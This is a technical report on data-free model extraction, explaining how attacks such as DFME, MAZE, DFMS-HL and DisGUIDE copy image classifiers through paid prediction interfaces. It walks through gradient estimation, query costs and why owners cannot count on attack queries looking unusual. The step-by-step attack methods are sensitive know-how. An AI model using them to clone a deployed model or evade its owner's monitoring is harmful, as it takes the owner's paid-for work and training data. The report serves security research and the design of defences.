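# Data-free model extraction: copying a model with synthesised queries, and why defences cannot assume those queries look unusual

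## How a model can be copied through its prediction interface

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can use the model but cannot look inside it. The copier sends inputs, records the outputs, and trains a second model to give the same outputs. In data-free model extraction, the copier also has no data from the model's field (no bird photographs, if the model identifies birds) and uses computer-generated inputs instead. This works better than one might expect, but many proposed defences assume that such inputs must look unusual and that the model's owner can therefore detect or mislead the copier.

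The way companies sell machine learning creates the opportunity to copy a model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes machine learning as a service, in which a provider keeps the model on its own computers and customers usually pay by the query. Customers get only a prediction interface, which accepts an input and returns the model's answer. The deployed model is the victim model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists substitute, student, surrogate and knockoff model among the names for the copy. This report uses "clone model", or "clone".

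The most obvious motive for copying a model is to save money. A customer who expects to send many queries can copy the model first and then query the copy for free, while the owner has paid for the training data, expert labels and computing. Other attackers want a copy to practise attacks on the original, such as finding messages that will get past a spam filter, or to extract information about private training data.

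### What the answers give away

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its network computes one raw score per class, and a final step called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. An interface may return the whole list, called a soft label, or only the top class, called a hard label. For a photograph of a sparrow, the soft label might be sparrow 0.70, finch 0.25, gull 0.05, and the hard label would be "sparrow". Customers like soft labels because they show how sure the model is. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the big providers and found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned them, Amazon to 16 significant digits.

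Those numbers are also good teaching material. Engineers have long used them in knowledge distillation, where a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", usually so that the small one can run more cheaply. Training a clone is much the same job. The attacker collects pairs of input and answer, then adjusts the clone's weights to shrink the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ yₖ log ŷₖ,

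where yₖ is the probability the victim gave to class k, ŷₖ is the clone's, and the sum runs over the classes. On the sparrow above, a clone that answers 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 has a loss of about 0.95. The loss bottoms out at about 0.75, when the clone gives the victim's own three numbers.

An engineer distilling a model normally has its training data, the correct labels and the teacher's raw scores. An attacker copying a model has none of these, but can still use a common distillation technique if the interface returns soft labels (a probability for each class). The attacker raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the "temperature", and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T above 1, this makes the small probabilities count for more in training.

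An owner might respond by returning less information with each prediction. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested this defence in *Knockoff Nets* on a classifier with 256 classes. When the classifier returned only the predicted label, the clone reached between 0.76 and 0.84 of the original's accuracy. That fraction rose to 0.91 with the top two probabilities and 0.96 with the top five. Rounding the full list to two decimals hardly hindered the attacker, whose clone reached 0.99.

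The attacker's main constraint is the query budget, the number of inputs it may send. Orekondy and colleagues allowed 60,000 queries in their main comparisons. They give the going rate for image recognition as $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so that budget would cost $60 to $120.

A clone can be scored on accuracy, which is how often it is right on real test data, or on fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the victim. Suppose the victim gets 10 test images in 100 wrong. A clone that makes the same ten mistakes and no others has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity, while one that gets ten different images wrong has the same accuracy but only 80% fidelity. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out this distinction and notes that someone stealing a model mostly cares about accuracy, whereas someone using the clone to prepare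 an attack on the victim also wants it to reproduce the victim's mistakes. A stricter goal is functional equivalence, which means agreement on every possible input. Training alone seldom gets near it. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) gives 93.4% as the best fidelity in a study that gave the attacker the victim's full training data and training settings.

### A model that falls to three queries

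For simple models no training is needed, only algebra, as Tramèr and colleagues showed. Take a model that tells two species of flower apart by petal width x₁ and petal length x₂, both in centimetres. It is a logistic regression, which means that the probability of species A is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5.

The attacker knows the form of the equation but not the two weights (2 and −1) or the bias (0.5). Taking the log-odds of the answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), undoes the curve and gives back z. Three queries then settle everything:

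| Query (width, length) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | bias = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | first weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

No such flowers exist, since every one of these petals has zero width or zero length. A weight worked out from these inputs is still right for real flowers, because the same formula holds over the whole range of inputs.

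The attacker could not have recovered the weights this way from hard labels. The three answers would have been A, A and B, which infinitely many models fit. Even with unlimited hard labels, the attacker could not distinguish weights of 2 and −1 with bias 0.5 from weights of 4 and −2 with bias 1, because both models draw the same line between the species. The attacker could still find that line, but would need more queries.

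A logistic model with d features generally has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover it. Tramèr and colleagues chose their queries at random and needed 41 on average and at most 113 across their test models, and the copies agreed perfectly with the originals. They estimated the cost on Google's platform at under ten cents. When the interface returned only class labels, the method that searches for points on the decision boundary needed about 2,050 queries on average, about fifty times as many.

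### Why deep networks cost more

The same equation-solving idea also works on a small neural network, though less directly. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one with 2,225 unknown parameters that classified census records. With 1,112 random queries, the clone matched it on 98.17% of test records but on only 94.32% of inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. With 11,125 queries, both figures passed 99.9%. The attackers could no longer solve for the parameters directly, so they trained the clone to fit the victim's answers. For a neural network, unlike a logistic model, training can settle on a solution that fits the collected answers but differs from the victim.

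A modern image classifier is harder to copy than the flower model, and not only because it has millions of weights. The flower model has the same slope everywhere, but a typical deep network divides its inputs into many regions, each with its own slopes, and a query reveals little about regions other than the one it falls in. Jagielski and colleagues proved a worst-case result by constructing small two-layer networks that give a non-zero output on at most a fraction p^(−k) of the possible inputs, where p is the number of values an input feature can take and k grows with the network's width. An attacker may need on the order of p^k queries just to find that region. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so k = 3 already means about 17 million queries.

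This is an upper limit on the difficulty rather than a forecast, because real classifiers are not built to hide things. The same paper makes the more practical point that natural data occupy a thin slice of the input space, so agreement on natural data is far easier to reach than agreement everywhere. An attacker needs the clone to behave well only on that slice, but has to find it first, and random inputs don't land in it. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in the conference version of *Knockoff Nets*, report that the approach of Tramèr and colleagues did no better than chance against their image models.

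### Where the queries come from

So an attacker on a deep network has to choose its inputs with some care, and there are three places to get them.

Copying a model is easiest with real data from the victim's own field, which need not be labelled because the victim supplies the labels. When Orekondy and colleagues queried four victims with the images they had been trained on, the clones reached between 0.92 and 1.05 times the victims' accuracy. One clone was more accurate than its victim (82.6% against 78.8%), which the researchers attribute to the regularising effect of soft labels. Few attackers have data that good, but public images are often close enough. Jagielski and colleagues used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images to attack a classifier trained on a billion proprietary ones.

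*Knockoff Nets* is best known for showing that the query pictures can be unrelated to the victim's training data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as a reference set, here that training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source. For a classifier trained on bird photographs, another bird photograph of the same sort is in-distribution, while a photograph of a dog or a square of coloured static is out-of-distribution.

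Orekondy and colleagues sent their victims 60,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 everyday categories:

| Victim's task | Victim's classes also in ImageNet | Victim accuracy | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

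In the bottom row, the clone learned to grade eye disease from the victim's answers about unrelated pictures, and scored more than twice the 20% expected from guessing. The probabilities the victim assigns to a picture of a dog evidently carry information about how it classifies eyes. Pretraining explains part of the result, since victims and clones all started from weights trained on ImageNet. The attacker's image set also included 42% of the object classifier's classes, so the queries were hardly unusual for that model.

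The same team used a learning procedure to choose which categories to draw from next, rewarding it for pictures that the victim answered confidently and the clone got wrong. Against the bird classifier, the procedure began to favour birds and other animals. The gain for birds was modest (69.7%, up from 68.0%), and there was a loss for eye disease. The result still matters because the attacker started with arbitrary photographs and its queries moved towards the victim's own subject.

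Knockoff Nets also copied a commercial service that reads facial characteristics, for about $30 in queries, and the clones reached 76% to 82% of its accuracy. The attackers used photographs of faces because the service gave no useful answer for pictures without one. A monitor checking for unusual inputs would have received photographs of faces, which are normal inputs for this service. Knockoff Nets remains a standard attack, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two attacks.

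An attacker with no suitable pictures can synthesise the queries. Wang and Luan (2026) distinguish this data-free extraction from data-based extraction in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, their survey of attacks on AI systems. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues assumed that the attacker could collect natural data, but expected progress in generative models to remove that need, as it since has. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into inputs, to produce queries the clone can learn from. *D-ADD* (2025) describes two common targets for the generator: inputs on which the victim is very confident, and inputs on which the victim's and clone's predictions differ. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), the early data-free attacks MAZE and DFME need millions of queries, where Knockoff Nets needs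 thousands. At one to two dollars per thousand queries, each million costs $1,000 to $2,000.

Nothing in these attacks requires the generator to make its inputs look like anything in particular, so early synthetic queries could be as strange as the impossible flowers. That strangeness would seem to give defenders an easy way to detect an attack. Relying on it means making the out-of-distribution assumption, which is that an attacker's queries differ detectably from the victim's training data or from what ordinary customers send. But the $30 face clone used ordinary photographs, and the bird attack drifted towards birds without being directed to. It is unclear whether defenders can count on an attacker's inputs looking strange, or whether the first attackers just had no reason to make them look normal.

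## How a generator learns to produce useful queries

Earlier attacks copied simple digit classifiers by sending random noise, but noise alone does not work on harder tasks. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) introduced DFME, and *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi) introduced a closely related attack. Both copy a deep image classifier without the attacker owning any images. The two papers appeared at the same computer-vision conference in 2021, and *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes them as the first solutions to the problem.

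Truong and colleagues measured how much the choice of pictures matters. They cloned two victims that each sort pictures into ten classes. One recognises the contents of small colour photographs (a standard collection called CIFAR-10) and the other reads digits from photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They sent each victim up to 50,000 distinct pictures from one source at a time and scored the clones on real test pictures:

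| Source of the queries | Clone of the photo classifier | Clone of the digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own training data | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Similar photographs (CIFAR-100) | 93.5% | not tested |
| The other victim's training data | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |
| Victim's own accuracy | 95.5% | 96.2% |

Guessing scores about 10%. An attacker can copy the digit reader with almost any queries, including static, but needs photographs similar to the training data to copy the photo classifier. Knockoff Nets got better results with unrelated pictures, but its clones started from pretrained weights. Truong and colleagues suspect that finding good substitute pictures for a hard task may cost an attacker nearly as much as training a model from scratch, which is a reason to train a generator to make the queries instead.

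### The game between the generator and the clone

The attacker works with three networks. The victim V sits behind its interface. The clone C and the generator G both belong to the attacker and both start out with random weights. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). The attacker shows that picture to the victim and to the clone, and computes a single number L for how far apart their answers are. Then the attacker trains both of its own networks on that number, in opposite directions:

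min over C, max over G, of E[ L( V(G(z)), C(G(z)) ) ]

E stands for the average over many random z. The attacker adjusts the clone's weights to make the disagreement smaller and the generator's weights to make it larger.

The idea comes from *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (2019), in which Fang, Song and colleagues wanted to compress models whose training data was unavailable. They call an image "easy" if the student network already matches its teacher on it, and "hard" if it does not. The student learns nothing new from easy images, and hard images become easy once it has learned them, so the generator has to keep changing what it produces.

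DFME's layout resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. DFME has no real pictures, and the victim and clone together replace the discriminator. The formula above rewards the generator only for pictures on which the victim and clone disagree.

### One round of the attack

DFME repeats the same round until the query budget runs out.

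1. The attacker draws 256 random vectors and the generator turns them into 256 pictures. The attacker sends the victim each picture together with a very slightly altered copy, and works out from the answers which changes to the picture would increase the disagreement. It then adjusts the generator's weights in that direction.
2. The attacker draws 256 new vectors, generates 256 new pictures, sends each to the victim once, and adjusts the clone's weights to bring its answers closer to the victim's. It does this five times, with fresh pictures each time.
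3. The attacker subtracts the queries it has used from the budget and starts again.

(The published pseudocode has a minus sign in the generator's update, which would make the disagreement shrink. The min-max formula requires a plus.)

The five-to-one ratio is a compromise. Extra generator steps produce harder pictures, but they waste queries if the clone then trains on too few of them. Fang and colleagues also settled on five. They warn against going much higher, because early pictures may be useless and a student that trains on them for too long becomes badly biased.

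MAZE adds a step that uses no queries. Kariyappa and colleagues store every picture they have used to train the clone, along with the victim's answer, and in each round they retrain the clone on ten batches from the store. Without this "experience replay", a network that trains on a changing stream of pictures tends to lose accuracy on the earlier ones.

Neither attack requires knowledge of the victim's architecture. Truong and colleagues copied a 34-layer network with an 18-layer one, reasoning that the attacker only needs a type of network that suits the task and has enough capacity.

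### Measuring the disagreement

The choice of L matters more than it might seem. The usual choice in distillation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ Vₖ ln(Vₖ / Cₖ),

where Vₖ and Cₖ are the probabilities that the victim and the clone give to class k. It is the cross-entropy loss from the sparrow example minus that loss's floor, so it reaches zero when the answers match. There the loss was 0.95 and the floor 0.75, which makes the KL divergence about 0.2.

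MAZE uses KL. DFME uses the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' logits (the raw scores that go into the softmax):

L1 = Σ |vₖ − cₖ|

The reason has to do with the end of the attack, when the clone is nearly right. Take a picture with two possible classes that the victim rates at 50:50, and let g be the clone's error in log-odds. The slope of each loss with respect to g determines how strong a training signal the attacker gets:

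| Clone's error g | Slope of KL | Slope of L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 1 |

The KL signal fades as the error shrinks. This is harmless in ordinary distillation, where training can stop once the error is small, but here the generator learns from the same signal and stops finding hard pictures without it. Fang and colleagues call this a "dying minmax game". Truong and colleagues support the point with a measurement and a derivation that they label a hypothesis. They found that as the clone's accuracy approached the victim's, the gradient of KL with respect to the picture shrank sharply, while the L1 gradient shrank later and by less. After 20 million queries, the photo clone had reached 88.1% accuracy with L1 and 76.7% with KL.

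L1 may not be essential, though, since Kariyappa and colleagues report nearly 90% on the same task with KL, more queries and replay.

L1 brings a complication of its own. It needs the victim's logits, and the interface returns probabilities. Taking logarithms almost solves this, because the softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, so each log-probability equals the logit minus a constant. The constant differs from picture to picture, and the attacker cannot see it. Truong and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities. For the sparrow:

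- probabilities 0.70, 0.25, 0.05
- logarithms −0.36, −1.39, −3.00, with mean −1.58
- recovered logits 1.22, 0.19, −1.42

If the clone's logits are 0.23, 0.23 and −0.46, which correspond to its answer of 0.40, 0.40, 0.20, the L1 disagreement is about 2.

Strictly, this recovers the logits minus their mean. In the three architectures that Truong and colleagues checked, that mean was almost exactly zero, and the recovered logits were off by about 0.00002 or less. Plain log-probabilities were off by 4 to 5, which is as large as the logits, and the photo clone that used them reached only 73.2%. The method needs the full list of probabilities, because a hard label gives the attacker no probabilities to take the logarithm of.

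### Estimating a slope from answers alone

Updating the clone is straightforward. The victim's answer to a picture does not depend on the clone's weights, so the attacker can treat it as a fixed target and use standard backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the loss to find the effect of each weight on it.

Updating the generator is harder. A change to one of its weights changes the picture, and a change to the picture changes the victim's answer as well as the clone's. Writing θ for the generator's weights and x for the picture, the chain rule gives

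∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ.

The attacker owns the generator, so they can compute ∂x/∂θ exactly. But ∂L/∂x, the effect of each pixel on the disagreement, depends on how the victim's answer changes with each pixel, and computing that by backpropagation requires the victim's weights. Fang and colleagues had the weights of the model they were compressing, but a customer of a prediction interface doesn't have the victim's.

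Both attacks therefore use a zeroth-order gradient estimate, meaning one that relies only on a function's values. It starts from the definition of a slope. For a small step ε,

L(x + ε) ≈ L(x) + ε · L′(x), and so L′(x) ≈ (L(x + ε) − L(x)) / ε.

This is called a forward difference. Suppose a picture has one pixel, of brightness x = 0.5. The victim's score is 4x², which the attacker doesn't know, and the clone's is 0.6x. With ε = 0.001:

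| Brightness | Victim's score | Clone's score | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.000000 | 0.3000 | 0.700000 |
| 0.501 | 1.004004 | 0.3006 | 0.703404 |

The estimate is 0.003404 / 0.001 = 3.404, close to the exact slope of 8x − 0.6 = 3.4. The attacker needed only two queries and no knowledge of the victim's formula. Because the estimate is positive, the attacker trains the generator towards a brighter pixel.

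A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. Nudging them one at a time would take 3,073 queries per picture. For a batch of 256 pictures that is almost 787,000, and a budget of 20 million would be gone after 25 generator steps. So the attacker nudges all the values at once, in a random direction u of length 1:

estimate = d · (L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε · u,

where d is the number of values. The fraction is the slope along u, and multiplying by u turns it back into a change to the picture. The factor d is there because a single random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient.

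A two-pixel example can be checked by hand. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 4). If the random direction is (0.6, −0.8), the slope along it is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.4, and the estimate is 2 × (−1.4) × (0.6, −0.8) = (−1.68, 2.24), which has the wrong sign for the first pixel. If the direction is (0.8, 0.6), the slope is 4.8 and the estimate is (7.68, 5.76). The two estimates average to exactly (3, 4) because the two directions are at right angles. The errors from random directions seldom cancel exactly, but the average still approaches the true gradient as more directions are used.

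When a picture has 3,072 values, one direction gives a very poor estimate of the gradient. The estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine typically around 0.02. But its sign is right, because apart from small errors due to the size of ε, it never points towards less disagreement. Truong and colleagues tested whether this is enough by running the attack on the photo classifier with one direction per picture. This trained a good clone, but when they reversed the estimate at random half the time, the clone never got past 20% accuracy.

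Both attacks estimate the gradient for the picture and then backpropagate it through the generator, rather than estimating it directly for the generator's millions of weights. Truong and colleagues credit this idea to MAZE. DFME also nudges the values just before the generator's last operation, which squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1, so the altered copy is still a valid input.

A step of 0.001 spread over 3,072 values changes each one by about 0.00002, but an ordinary image file stores colours in increments of about 0.008 on this scale. An interface that accepts only such files would round most of the change away, so the attacker would have to take bigger steps and accept a cruder estimate.

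*ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026), which came after the two attacks, uses the technique without a generator. It applies the technique directly to noise images until the teacher network confidently assigns them to a chosen class.

### Counting the queries

With a batch of B pictures, n_G generator steps, n_C clone steps and m random directions, a round costs

B × (n_G × (m + 1) + n_C) queries.

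The "+ 1" counts the unaltered picture, which the attacker must also send. DFME and MAZE both use one generator step and five clone steps per round. DFME uses batches of 256 pictures and one direction, so a round takes 256 × (2 + 5) = 1,792 queries, and a budget of 20 million allows about 11,160 rounds. MAZE uses batches of 128 and ten directions, so a round takes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries, and a budget of 30 million is enough for about 14,650 rounds.

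The number of directions thus decides how the attacker divides its budget. In DFME 71% of the queries train the clone directly. With ten directions that share falls to 31%, and the rest go into better estimates for the generator. Truong and colleagues counted the queries that the photo clone needed to reach 85% accuracy:

| Directions per picture | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of queries | 10.04 | 10.02 | 16.33 | 13.80 | 20.00 |

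The results are uneven, but estimates that use fewer queries do better overall. Truong and colleagues suggest that precision is wasted early in training, when the clone is still close to random and provides little useful signal for training the generator.

### How good the clones were

| Attack | Victim's task | Queries | Victim accuracy | Clone accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | House-number digits (SVHN) | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% | 0.99 |
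| DFME | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 0.92 |
| MAZE | House-number digits (SVHN) | 5 million | 95.25% | 93.85% | 0.99 |
| MAZE | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 5 million | 91.04% | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| MAZE | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 30 million | 97.43% | 88.31% | 0.91 |
| MAZE | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% | 0.97 |

With 30 million queries DFME reached 89.9% on photographs, the same as MAZE. MAZE's ratio is higher only because its victim was weaker.

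Truong and colleagues say their attack, DFME, beats MAZE, but they compared it with their own reconstruction of MAZE because Kariyappa and colleagues had declined to share their code. That reconstruction reached 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about half of what Kariyappa and colleagues report. DFME also performed poorly when Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*. With 20 million queries against two CIFAR-10 victims, the clones reached only 40.6% and 31.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they stayed below 8%. Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune DFME carefully, but a gap that large calls for some caution about the published accuracies.

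The most likely cause is tuning. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy seems sensitive to the training settings and that their query budgets leave out the queries they used to find good settings. A real attacker, unlike a researcher, would also have no data from the victim's field, and so no test set for checking which settings worked.

At $1 to $2 per thousand queries, using DFME to clone a photo classifier would cost $20,000 to $40,000, and a digit classifier $2,000 to $4,000. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) calls this kind of attack costly and impractical because of this expense, though later attacks need far fewer queries. Cake Lab, Truong's research group, argues on its project page, *Data-Free Model Extraction*, that the attack threatens models running on customers' own devices more than online services, since an attacker can usually query on-device models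 without limit or charge.

### Why such strange pictures teach the clone anything

A generator with random weights produces pure noise (*DiMEx*, 2026), and training it on disagreement doesn't make its images realistic. Truong and colleagues printed four images that their generator produced near the end of the CIFAR-10 attack and saw no resemblance to the training photographs. Kariyappa and colleagues describe their synthetic data as out-of-distribution.

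Yet these pictures clearly differ from noise in some way that matters, since the photo clone stayed at 10% accuracy when trained on random noise. It also isn't enough for the victim to assign the noise to a class. In one experiment, *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) used full access to a CIFAR-10 classifier to adjust noise images to fit classes chosen in advance, then trained new networks on them. Those networks reached about 13.5% accuracy. An image of this kind shows a student one way to trigger the answer "cat", but little about where the boundary between cats and dogs lies.

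Training on pictures chosen because the clone and the victim disagree on them corrects the clone's current errors. Fang and colleagues point out that average disagreement is higher over hard pictures than over all possible pictures, which include easy ones. If the attacker keeps finding hard pictures and training until the average disagreement on them is small, the average over all pictures must be small too, although nobody has measured it. As with the impossible flowers, the victim's answer to a nonsensical input still limits what its weights could be.

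The argument has two weaknesses. It holds only while the generator finds the hard pictures, and generators miss some of them. D also averages over all possible pictures, nearly all of which are static, so a small D does not guarantee agreement on the tiny fraction that are photographs. Experiments found that the clone does well on photographs, but the argument alone would not have predicted this. *Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (2021) attributes the success to coverage, since a generator that keeps producing abnormal pictures eventually spreads them over much of the input space, but adds that this is an inefficient way to generate data. *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) explains part of the inefficiency by noting that some of the pictures that cause the most disagreement are outliers,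 from which a student learns little.

DFME and MAZE could be inefficient because no one was monitoring their queries. Truong's (2021) thesis *Protecting Model Confidentiality for Machine Learning as a Service*, which covers the same attack, explicitly states the assumption that the victim answers every query and has no detector. An owner who checked would find millions of unrecognisable images from one customer. In DFME, two in every seven queries would also belong to nearly identical pairs, a pattern that would remain even if the images looked natural.

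Kariyappa and colleagues also tried giving the attacker 100 real pictures from the victim's training set, roughly 0.2% of it. They added a third network that estimates how far the generator's pictures are from the real ones, and trained the generator to reduce that distance while still making the victim and the clone disagree. The generator's output moved closer to the victim's training data, the clones reached between 0.97 and 1.0 of the victims' accuracy, and the attack needed between 2 and 24 times fewer queries for the same accuracy. The experiment had no detector to fool, so the attacker gained from more realistic queries because the clone learned faster from them.

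## Attacks that need fewer queries or only labels

DFME uses two of every seven queries to estimate the slope that trains its generator, and the estimate works only if the interface returns probabilities. Most later attacks drop this estimate and train the generator on the clone's gradient, which the attacker can compute exactly without querying the victim.

### What a hard label leaves out

Suppose a victim sorts birds into three classes and gives these answers for three photographs:

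| Photograph | Sparrow | Finch | Gull | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | sparrow |
| B | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | sparrow |
| C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | sparrow |

An attacker with soft labels learns that A looks a little like a finch, that B is nearly a three-way tie and that C is easy to classify, while an attacker with hard labels learns only that the model labels all three "sparrow". As in the flower example, the soft label for A gives two equations. The log-odds of sparrow over finch are ln(0.70/0.25) = 1.03, and those of sparrow over gull are ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.64. The hard label gives only two inequalities, that both log-odds are above zero, and B and C satisfy them too.

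Hard labels also distort the training. The cross-entropy loss becomes −ln ŷ, where ŷ is the clone's probability for the class that the victim named. A clone that answers query A with the victim's own probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.36, while one that answers 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.02. Training on that label therefore pushes even a perfect copy towards overconfidence.

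Hard labels harm the gradient estimate most. When DFME alters photograph A slightly, the sparrow probability might fall from 0.7000 to 0.6999, but the hard label is "sparrow" before and after, so the measured change is zero. If the photograph lies right on a boundary, the label flips and the estimate is enormous. In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues compared estimated gradients with the true ones and found that DFME's method did much worse with hard labels.

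An owner can stop DFME by returning only the top class, without losing accuracy. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) set out to show in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* that this is not enough. They also point out that an attacker who reads only the top class is unaffected by any defence that changes the probabilities but not the top class. An earlier hard-label attack, ZSDB3KD, needed four billion queries to train a copy with 50.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the victim had 93.7%.

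### Training the generator without the victim

Sanyal and colleagues' attack, DFMS-HL, goes like this:

1. The attacker draws 50,000 pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles, at random sizes and places on plain backgrounds, and turns them grey. A generative adversarial network learns to produce similar pictures.
2. The attacker sends the victim 50,000 pictures and trains a first clone on the labels.
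3. Using that clone, the attacker adjusts the generator until its pictures are spread evenly over the classes, then trains a fresh clone on another 50,000 queries.
4. Generator and clone take turns, one step each, until the budget runs out.

The even spread comes from the class-diversity loss. The attacker averages the clone's probabilities over a batch of pictures to get αₖ for each class k, then adjusts the generator to minimise Σ αₖ ln αₖ. With three classes, a batch that the clone is certain contains only sparrows has averages of 1, 0, 0 and a loss of 0. Averages of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 give −0.64, and a perfectly even batch gives the minimum, −1.10. Ideally the attacker would use the victim's averages, but the clone's are an approximation that improves as the attack goes on.

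Class balance matters more with hard labels than with soft ones. If the generator never produces a picture that the victim labels "gull", an attacker with soft labels still gets a gull probability for every sparrow and finch, while an attacker with hard labels gets no information about gulls. In Sanyal and colleagues' tests, the class-balancing term added about 6 points of accuracy.

DFMS-HL trains its generator only to produce images that resemble the shapes and cover the classes, whereas DFME trains its generator to produce images on which the clone and victim disagree. DFMS-HL's clone reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8 million hard labels, close to what DFME's reached from 20 million soft labels. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 43.6%.

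Sanyal and colleagues then replaced the shapes with CIFAR-10 photographs, and the CIFAR-100 clone's accuracy rose 29 points to 72.8% on the same 10 million queries. As with MAZE's hundred real pictures, the attacker did better because the queries looked more natural. Beetham and colleagues object that even the shapes break the data-free rule. That seems harsh, since anyone can draw simple shapes, but the objection is fair for the photographs.

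### Two clones in place of a clone and a victim

Disagreement is still a good guide to useful pictures, and the attacker can look for it without the victim by training two clones. If the clones give different answers to a picture, at least one of them must differ from the victim. Beetham and colleagues express this with the triangle inequality:

|C₁ − C₂| ≤ |C₁ − V| + |C₂ − V|

The left side is the gap between the clones, and the right side is their combined error. Here is how it works out for the probability of "sparrow" on a single picture:

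| Clone 1 | Clone 2 | Victim | Gap between clones | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The generator is trained to produce pictures with a large gap between the clones, and because the attacker owns both clones, ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient. The gap is only a lower bound on the clones' combined error. In the last row the clones make the same mistake, so the generator is not rewarded for producing that picture. Beetham and colleagues write that widening the gap ensures that one clone is moving away from the victim. This is a bit too strong, because in the second row the gap could grow to 1.0 before the combined error had to grow at all. Their measurements are better evidence for the method. They computed the gradient that full access to the victim would give, and the two-clone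 gradient was closer to it than DFME's estimate was, with both soft and hard labels.

*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) builds a full attack on the same idea. Its two clones train on identical pictures and differ only in their random starting weights, so the second clone needs extra computing time but no extra queries. DisGUIDE also uses the class-diversity loss from DFMS-HL and experience replay from MAZE. Each round has one generator step, one batch of 256 new queries, and three batches from a store of up to a million old ones.

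With 20 million queries, that schedule allows about 78,000 generator updates, compared with about 11,000 for DFME. Including replay, the clones train on about 312,000 batches, compared with 56,000 for DFME. DisGUIDE matched DFME's 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 3.13 million queries. Dropping the gradient estimate alone would have saved only two queries in seven, so most of the saving must come from better images and more reuse of them.

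Attacks now commonly reuse the images they generate. DFHL-RS (Wang and Luan, 2024), another hard-label attack, generates images near the decision boundaries and trains on them repeatedly. The returns diminish with more reuse. Going from one replay batch per round to five raised DisGUIDE's soft-label accuracy from 92.3% to 93.7% but lengthened the attack from 7 hours to 15.

Rosenthal and colleagues printed some of DisGUIDE's images and say that they look nothing like the training data. However, DisGUIDE's queries are harder to spot than DFME's in one respect, because the attacker no longer sends slightly altered copies of each one.

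### Keeping the queries varied

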